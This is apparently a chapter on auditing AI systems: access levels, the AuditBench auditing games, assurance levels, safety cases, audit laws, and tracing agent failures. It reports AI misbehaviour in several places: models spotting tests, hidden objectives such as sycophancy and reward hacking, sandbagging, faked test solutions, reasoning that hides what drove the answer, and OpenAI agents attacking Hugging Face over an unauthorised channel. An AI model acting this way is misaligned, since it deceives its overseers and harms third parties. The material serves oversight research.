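With black-box access, an auditor can send a system inputs and read its outputs, but can't look inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first prominent case for giving auditors more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the compatible argument that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. By querying a system, an auditor can get evidence about that specific system and try situations that have not yet come up, whatever kind of model it uses.

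That paper also goes too far in claiming that the results of such queries are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. A model may recognise the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, and the company may use different filters or tools with its customers.

An auditor who can only query a system can prove that it can give a bad answer and, with enough realistic requests, estimate its failure rate. But a filter may block the auditor's attempts, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also test versions without safeguards, to see what could happen if a user got past the safeguards.

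An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations (white-box access) can retrain the model to find out whether it has an ability it did not display, or look for internal signs of test awareness. The methods that Angell and colleagues used to estimate very small failure probabilities also need this access.

An auditor needs test logs to find out whether a developer ran an evaluation ten times and published the best result, because neither querying the model nor inspecting its weights would reveal this. The auditor also needs records of computing use to look for models the company has not disclosed. Interviews can turn up problems that no one wrote down. At Michigan's unemployment agency, where managers defended MIDAS against internal warnings, a few confidential interviews might have been enough to prompt a recount.

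### Testing the auditors

Researchers measure how often auditors find a real problem by running auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others search for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams examine a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. It also reports that in a game run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

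Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people can't play the same game again once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor instead, so researchers can repeat the search as often as they like. The benchmark has 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

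The auditing agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model and ends with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if any of the ten is right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, with these results for some of them:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied user sampling | 53.2% |
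| Chat and varied prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri's test transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer. "Varied" means that a second model wrote many different prompts for the tool. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent underused them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

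Petri is a program that tests models in set scenarios. When an auditing agent was given Petri's transcripts, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The agent relied on the transcripts and explored less on its own. An auditor could avoid this by completing an open-ended search before reading any transcripts.

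White-box tools gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Honesty steering, which changes a model's activations to make it more truthful, led models to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

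This result mainly shows that one fairly small model made poor use of these particular tools. A human expert might do better, so it isn't strong evidence against giving auditors white-box access. In one case, a tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue because the audited model had been faking solutions to pass tests. But the auditing agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

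A clean audit is weaker evidence when the audit has a lower detection rate. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the audit would catch it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability to 9.5%. At the 22.2% detection rate of the hardest group, a clean result lowers it only to 16%.

Even these figures may overstate the auditor's performance. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. In a real audit, someone would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was true. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. But a more capable agent would probably find more behaviours.

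### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence readers can have in an auditor's conclusion. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor. For a favourable report, the levels work roughly as follows:

| Level | Time and access | What a reader can believe | What may still be wrong | Estimated cost |
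|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system | Practice may differ from the documents; the company may have hidden something | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews, partial access to internals | The audited model is the one in use, and the company followed its rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
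| 3, high | Years; all models, training data and relevant staff | The conclusion is very likely true, and there are no large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Even deliberate deception would quickly come to light | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

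The group recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, it considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, and it called its cost estimates highly uncertain.

Readers gain the most when an audit moves from level 1 to level 2. A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while a level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and can catch it publishing only the favourable ones. A typical level 2 finding is that the company followed its release procedure for a given model. This is useful, but a reader who wants the model's failure rate still needs a separate measurement.

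### Safety cases

An auditor can work faster if the developer has already set out why it thinks the system is safe. A developer can do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for advanced models.

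The refund agent's safety case might start from the claim that the agent misdirects at most one payment a month on average. Two claims support this: the agent attempts at most ten misdirected payments a month, and a separate program blocks at least 90% of them. The shop would support the first by replaying recorded requests and the second by testing the blocking program. An auditor can then look for the weakest part of the argument. If refunds to gift cards bypass the program, the argument fails even if the replay was good.

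In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities bring new complications that make rigorous safety arguments harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

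OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, attack their own test environments to find ways out, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

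These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy them and still cause harm in later use. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. The reviewers it names are OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. Outsiders still need access to the evidence to judge whether the argument in a safety case holds.

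### What the law requires

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules. The Illinois law adds an annual third-party audit of the developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

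The duty applies to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, reports that a developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The developer must also publish a redacted version and send copies to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

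Each large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models, according to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page.

Complying with such a law doesn't show how often a model fails. A developer could assess every catastrophic risk, carry out every safeguard in its framework and pass its audit without anyone measuring how often its model misstates a refund deadline. Even for catastrophic risks, the auditor may confirm only that the company made the required assessment, not that the assessment was right.

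Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power when a developer's documents leave it unclear whether the developer complies with the Act, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through an interface or to the source code. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Unlike the Illinois audits, these evaluations are not annual, so a developer may go years without one.

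Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That same month, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

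### The first embedded assessors at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, with six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

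On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer engagements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study, by a team of six, of whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in studying models' internals, will monitor training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

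Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence if a model could plan subversion without leaving any trace in its reasoning.

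Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Assessors cannot access the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

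The terms for publication are better than the terms for access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

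Apollo's four-month examination, which included staff interviews, resembles level 2 in the standard set by Brundage and colleagues. But a level 2 auditor also examines the company's broader practices, which these claims do not cover. A favourable report is therefore evidence about the models and records that Apollo examined, but little evidence about the rest of the company.

### Payment, security and missing standards

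An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the company that pays. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At level 3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants who audit US public companies. These are mostly proposals, and the Illinois law makes developers hire their own auditors, so auditors there will still have a reason to please their clients.

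Giving auditors access also creates a security risk, because a thief could steal a model or a trade secret from an auditor's laptop. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Working on the company's own machines protects the model but may let the company see the tests, and it could then train its next model to pass them. Auditors can also run tests in a secure computing environment that hides the model from the auditor and the tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only with small systems that were not in production.

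OpenAI has responded to complaints about its assessors by saying that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards, or they may turn into box-ticking. But an auditor can check a precise claim without an industry standard. For example, the payment company's auditor can establish whether the refund agent misdirected more than 20 payments in June. For now, the shop and the payment company would have to decide between themselves whether 20 is acceptable.

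## Tracing a failure to a component or a step

An audit can establish that the refund agent misdirected 25 payments in June, but the shop still has to find out why. The cause may lie in the servers that run the model, the scaffold, the prompt, the model itself, or one bad decision in the middle of a run. A search for it has four steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone changes the system, save the trace, the data that the tools returned and the version of every component.
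2. Reproduce the failure. Run the same case several times under the same conditions and record how often it fails.
3. Swap one component at a time. Start with the serving infrastructure, then try the scaffold, the prompt and the model version, keeping everything else the same.
4. Test the suspected cause. Replay the failed cases with only that cause removed, and replay them unchanged for comparison.

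Infrastructure comes first because a business that rents its model from a provider may not know when the provider changes its servers. The model version comes last because a new model can change the answer to almost any request, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Preserving and reproducing a failure

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says that each step in a run's trace should include the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the environment's response. The trace of a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens.

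Such a record is enough to read what happened, but not to run the task again. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied debugging by replay in *DoVer*. They could not use other researchers' published logs of failed runs because the logs contained only the agents' messages, so they had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint of the whole system at every step. A checkpoint for the refund agent would have to include the order database as it was at that step. If a clerk has since refunded the customer, the agent will correctly refuse the request today, and the rerun will not reproduce its mistake from June.

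Rabanser and colleagues found that agents vary from run to run even at a temperature of zero, so a complete checkpoint may not be enough to reproduce a failure. Huo and colleagues point out that when a failure doesn't recur, the developer may be unable to tell whether it came from a real defect, an unlucky sample, a condition in the environment or some mixture of these.

To diagnose an intermittent failure, an engineer needs to reproduce its rate rather than a single failure. Suppose a request fails 10% of the time. A single rerun will succeed nine times out of ten, and the engineer may dismiss the original failure as a one-off. It takes 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A useless repair can also look good, because five reruns in a row would succeed 59% of the time with no repair at all.

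Reruns also help narrow the search. If the shop's 1,300 monthly failures come from a small group of requests that always fail, nearly all of them will recur on the first rerun, and the engineer can look for what they have in common. If every request has the same 1.3% chance of failing, most failures will not recur in dozens of reruns, and reading individual traces is less likely to help.

### When two changes cause a failure together

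In another invented example, the refund agent's failure rate rises from 1.3% to 3% in the same month that the shop changes the model, the prompt and the tool interface to its order database. The shop should first check that the rise is real. The imperfect grader described earlier flagged 3% of replies when the true rate was 1.3%, so the same jump would appear if someone forgot to correct the count for the grader's errors. A change in the mix of requests could also explain it.

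Suppose the rise is real. One engineer starts with the old system and tries each new component in turn. The failure rate stays at 1.3% all three times, so none of the changes seems to be responsible. A second engineer starts with the new system, restores the old model, sees the rate fall to 1.3% and blames the model. A third restores the old prompt, sees the same improvement and blames the prompt. To find out who is right, the shop replays the same 1,140 recorded requests with all eight combinations, using simulated payments:

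| Model | Prompt | Tool interface | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 15 | 1.3% |
| Old | Old | New | 14 | 1.2% |
| Old | New | Old | 16 | 1.4% |
| Old | New | New | 15 | 1.3% |
| New | Old | Old | 14 | 1.2% |
| New | Old | New | 16 | 1.4% |
| New | New | Old | 34 | 3.0% |
| New | New | New | 35 | 3.1% |

The failure rate rises only when the new model is used with the new prompt, so neither causes the increase by itself. The tool interface makes no difference.

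The number of trials comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.013 × 0.987 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.013)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Testing all eight combinations takes 9,120 trials. To show that the model and the prompt matter only together, the shop has to compare four rates instead of two, which takes about 1,840 trials for each pairing of model and prompt. It already has 2,280 for each, because it can combine the trials from the two tool interfaces.

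This assumes perfect grading. The shop's imperfect grader would make the difference harder to detect, so the shop would need about 3,160 trials per combination. Each further change also doubles the number of combinations, so ten simultaneous changes would give 1,024. This is a good reason to release changes separately.

The eight tests locate the problem, but they don't explain it. Suppose the traces show the agent refusing returns still within the 30 days. Someone had cut a sentence from the old prompt saying that the return window starts on the day of delivery. Without that sentence, the old model still counted from delivery, but the new model counts from the day of purchase. To test this explanation, the shop puts the sentence back, changes nothing else and replays the requests. If the rate returns to 1.3%, the missing sentence explains the whole rise. If it falls only to 2%, the sentence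 explains about 60% of the rise, and something else accounts for the rest.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Failure attribution is the search for the component or step that caused a failure. If an agent takes fifty steps on a task and the result is wrong, its developer may want to know which step caused the error. Much of the research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. One agent might write the plan while another browses the web.

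Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this problem, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer research questions. Three human experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step for each failure. This took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, partly because they often had to visit the same web pages as the agent to see whether the information was there. They were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

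The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the cause in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly halving the log and keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step worked best for naming the step, with 14.2%, but random guessing would have scored about 12%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

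The methods were more useful when the researchers allowed some error or looked at many failures together. On the longer logs, the method that read the whole log at once picked a step within five of the correct one 43% of the time. All three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across one system's failures. A developer could therefore have used them to decide which agent to work on first, but not to explain a particular failure.

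### How far attribution has improved

Results on the same benchmark are much better in 2026. It has two parts, with short runs from automatically generated systems and longer runs from a system that people designed. These figures show how often each method named the right step:

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
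| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Best current model, asked directly | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The main difficulty is that a later step often looks worse than the step that caused the failure. If the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order at step 3, nothing looks odd until step 8, when the payment system rejects the amount and the agent starts retrying. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. Their method, SOAP, scores each step by how unusual it looks, then adds part of the scores of the later steps that depend on it. Suppose step 3 scores 2, step 8 scores 5, and only step 8 depends on step 3. If SOAP adds 80% of the later score, step 3 rises to 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 and overtakes step 8.

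*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go without seeing the agent's intermediate steps, because an agent's later reasoning can be consistent with an early mistake. It then looks for departures from that description and traces which later steps the error affected. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to rank the steps, using the internal activations of a language model that reads the trace.

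The figures in the last row come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026). They just asked current models to name the step. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. Much of the progress since 2025 may therefore come from better models rather than special methods.

The table can't show which method is best, because the researchers used different test sets, some of them very small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested on 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 11 of the 28 long runs, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. Even the best methods name the wrong step in nearly half of the short runs and more than half of the long ones.

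Attribution works much better for systems similar to those in the training examples. Jin and colleagues reached 84% and 91% on two other benchmarks after training on examples from each. Those benchmarks are also easier, since random guessing scores 26% on one of them. A developer might get better results than those on Who&When by training on many failures from its own agent, but someone would have to label those failures first.

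### Why a model's answer can be worse than its activations

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models fail at attribution because they lack the necessary information. They gave the traces to seven small open-weight models and trained linear probes on the models' activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns activations into a score, in this case for how likely a step is to be the decisive one.

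When asked to name the faulty step in the short runs, Qwen 7B was right at most 14% of the time. A probe on its activations was right 48% of the time. The researchers conclude that the activations contain information about the faulty step that the model's answers don't reflect.

They then tried to connect the two. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers found heads that concentrated on the faulty step and used them to influence the heads that determine the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short runs to 30%. The method was also more accurate than every prompting method for all seven models in both parts of the benchmark, although on the long runs Qwen 7B gained only one correct answer.

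The comparison between probes and prompts is uneven because the probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted models had none. A probe might partly learn where in a run annotators tend to place the blame. The small models also remained less accurate than the best large ones, which needed no internal changes.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

All these methods identify a step that may have caused the failure. To test this, a developer can correct the step, let the agent continue from there and see whether it succeeds.

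*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to label failures automatically. A model worked through each failed run from the beginning, correcting one step at a time and rerunning the rest, until a correction led to success. The researchers also damaged one step in each of a set of successful runs. If a run then failed, they knew that the damaged step was the decisive one. The two techniques produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, although planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones.

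Ma and colleagues built DoVer, a debugging system based on replay. It divides a failed run into trials, each of which begins when the agents make a new plan. For each trial, a model suggests what went wrong and rewrites the plan or an instruction to fix it. DoVer then restores the checkpoint just before the change and continues from there three times. It treats the suggestion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs but make little or no progress. It treats all other results as partial or inconclusive.

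The reruns succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on three sets of research questions and 49% of the time on a set of mathematics problems. Two simpler methods, which gave the agents feedback only at the end of a run, corrected none of 26 failures on one of the sets.

Replay can rule out a suspected cause as well as confirm one. In one case, the suspected cause was the web-browsing agent's failure to find a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, and it did, but the run still failed. The agent had already opened the file in the original run.

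Between 29% and 67% of the tests on research questions were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. In one test, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

A replay needs a control, because an agent that varies from run to run may succeed the second time without the correction. If an unchanged rerun would succeed 30% of the time, at least two of three reruns would succeed 22% of the time, and DoVer would confirm a useless correction that often. The two simpler methods don't measure the success rate of unchanged reruns, because they don't restart the agent mid-run. The developer should restart the run from the same checkpoint with and without the correction, and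 compare the success rates.

The correction can also give the agent too much help. If an engineer tells the refund agent at step 2 exactly which account to pay, the run may succeed even though nothing was wrong with step 2. This problem is acute in *AgenTracer*, because the model that corrects steps has access to the right answer and must fix a step without revealing it.

### Whether there is always one decisive step

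Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong order at step 3, ignores a warning that the names don't match at step 7, and sends the money at step 9. Correcting any of these steps would have prevented the mistaken refund. The benchmark's rule attributes the failure to step 3 because it is the earliest of the three. The shop might reasonably care more about step 9, because an ordinary program can check the account there regardless of earlier mistakes.

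In other runs, no single correction is enough. If the agent has both the wrong customer and the wrong amount, fixing only one still leaves the payment wrong. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right outcome, although they focus on cases where that set is a single step.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the human labels in Who&When and found 14 of them uncertain, for one or more of these reasons:

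- In nine cases, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt could have its own decisive error.
- In five cases, two agents shared the blame. One told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven cases, the reviewers saw no clear error at the step that the experts had chosen.

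GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Some of the low scores on this benchmark therefore reflect doubtful labels, and with such labels even a method that reasons correctly could not reach perfect accuracy.

*TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, reports better agreement. Two annotators marked the earliest decisive step and reached a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also wrote corrections for their chosen steps and reran the agent. The study treats the results as evidence that the chosen step contributed to the failure, but not that it was the only cause.

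Part of the disagreement comes from how the step responsible for a failure is defined. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that once that step is corrected, the later steps go right as well. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive even if it did no harm, because a run succeeds if everything after the correction goes right. Jin and colleagues assume instead that the agent continues by itself after the correction, so it may fail again through a new mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses the origin of a failure, defined as the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. The run may still be recoverable long after that step.

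When several steps qualify, *DeFA* (2026) has a model choose the one that most directly explains the failure. In its example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The method selects step 16, as the human experts did.

Which step counts as "the decisive step" therefore often depends on a convention for choosing among several causes. This is acceptable for a benchmark if everyone uses the same convention. A developer who wants to prevent future failures will learn more from a list of all the steps where a correction works, with the success rate for each.

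### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. At first the decline looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models.

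Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the dates of two bugs from Anthropic's status page. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and became worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first of these bugs appeared.

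Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. One bug sent requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a benchmark of 500 tasks would have sent only about four requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise in complaints with that change.

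The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made examples harder to find and reproduce.

Specific examples from users helped the engineers separate the bugs. The hardest was a fault in how one type of chip selected the next token. The engineers reduced it to a short program that gave wrong results on that chip and correct results on ordinary processors. Since only the hardware differed, this was strong evidence that the fault was specific to the chip. An engineer who had started by comparing model versions or prompts would have been investigating the wrong cause.

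### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains why the company released the update anyway.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small comparison test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figures to support their impression, and the company released the update.

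By 27 April, two days after the release, users' reactions had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Restoring the old model is a component swap, and the return to normal behaviour was good evidence that the update had caused the sycophancy. The swap could not show which part of the update was responsible, because OpenAI had made several changes, including to how it used user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI particularly suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

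The pattern is the same as in the refund example, but it is much harder to test. The shop can switch prompts in seconds, while OpenAI would have had to train eight versions of the model to test every combination of three training changes. Evidence from the training data or the model's internals might narrow the search, but the published account offers only a plausible hypothesis about the exact cause.

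### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

The evaluation assumed that its agents were isolated from one another and from outside systems. A test of hacking ability scores the assigned task, and you can't tell from the score whether the agents are also doing something elsewhere. The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had linked it to its own test.

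The main evidence came from the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (26 August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them, and less to steal the answers.

The agents' motive is less certain than their participation. Records of messages and actions can show that an agent took part, but investigators have to infer its motive from its written reasoning, which may be incomplete. The investigators also relied on error-prone AI agents for much of the analysis, which adds to the doubt. A replay could help test the explanation. For instance, investigators could tell the agents exactly how the scorer works and see whether they still attack. The replay would have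 to run in a sealed simulation, because repeating the attack on a real company would be irresponsible.

Investigators could not have attributed this failure to a single step, because the attack would presumably have continued even if one of the 700 agents had behaved correctly. No agent's mistake was therefore decisive under the Who&When definition. It is more useful to examine the conditions that the agents shared, such as the model, the task, the scoring rule and the failed isolation. Investigators can test these the way the shop tested its prompt, by changing them one at a time and in combination.

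## Looking inside the model for the cause

Replaying a run can identify the step where it went wrong, but it doesn't explain why the model took that step. Suppose the refund agent approves a refund 45 days after delivery. The customer had written that the parcel arrived damaged and that a manager had already agreed to the refund, and the agent's written reasoning cites the damage. The shop replays the request 100 times in each of three versions (invented numbers):

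| Version of the request | Refunds approved |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 |
| Without the claim about damage | 78 |
| Without the claim about the manager | 6 |

An explanation helps with a diagnosis if it predicts which change would remove the failure. The agent's stated reason, that the parcel was damaged, is plausible but fails this test, because rewriting the rules on damaged goods would make the failure only slightly less common. The explanation that the agent gives way when a customer claims a manager's approval passes the test.

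The shop still needs explanations, because a long conversation contains too many details to remove one by one. Some causes also lie in the weights or the training data, and editing the request can't remove those.

### The model's own account

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it the cheapest explanation to obtain. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues measured how often this reasoning mentions something that changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on more models. The design works like this:

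1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. The hint might be a professor's opinion, an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

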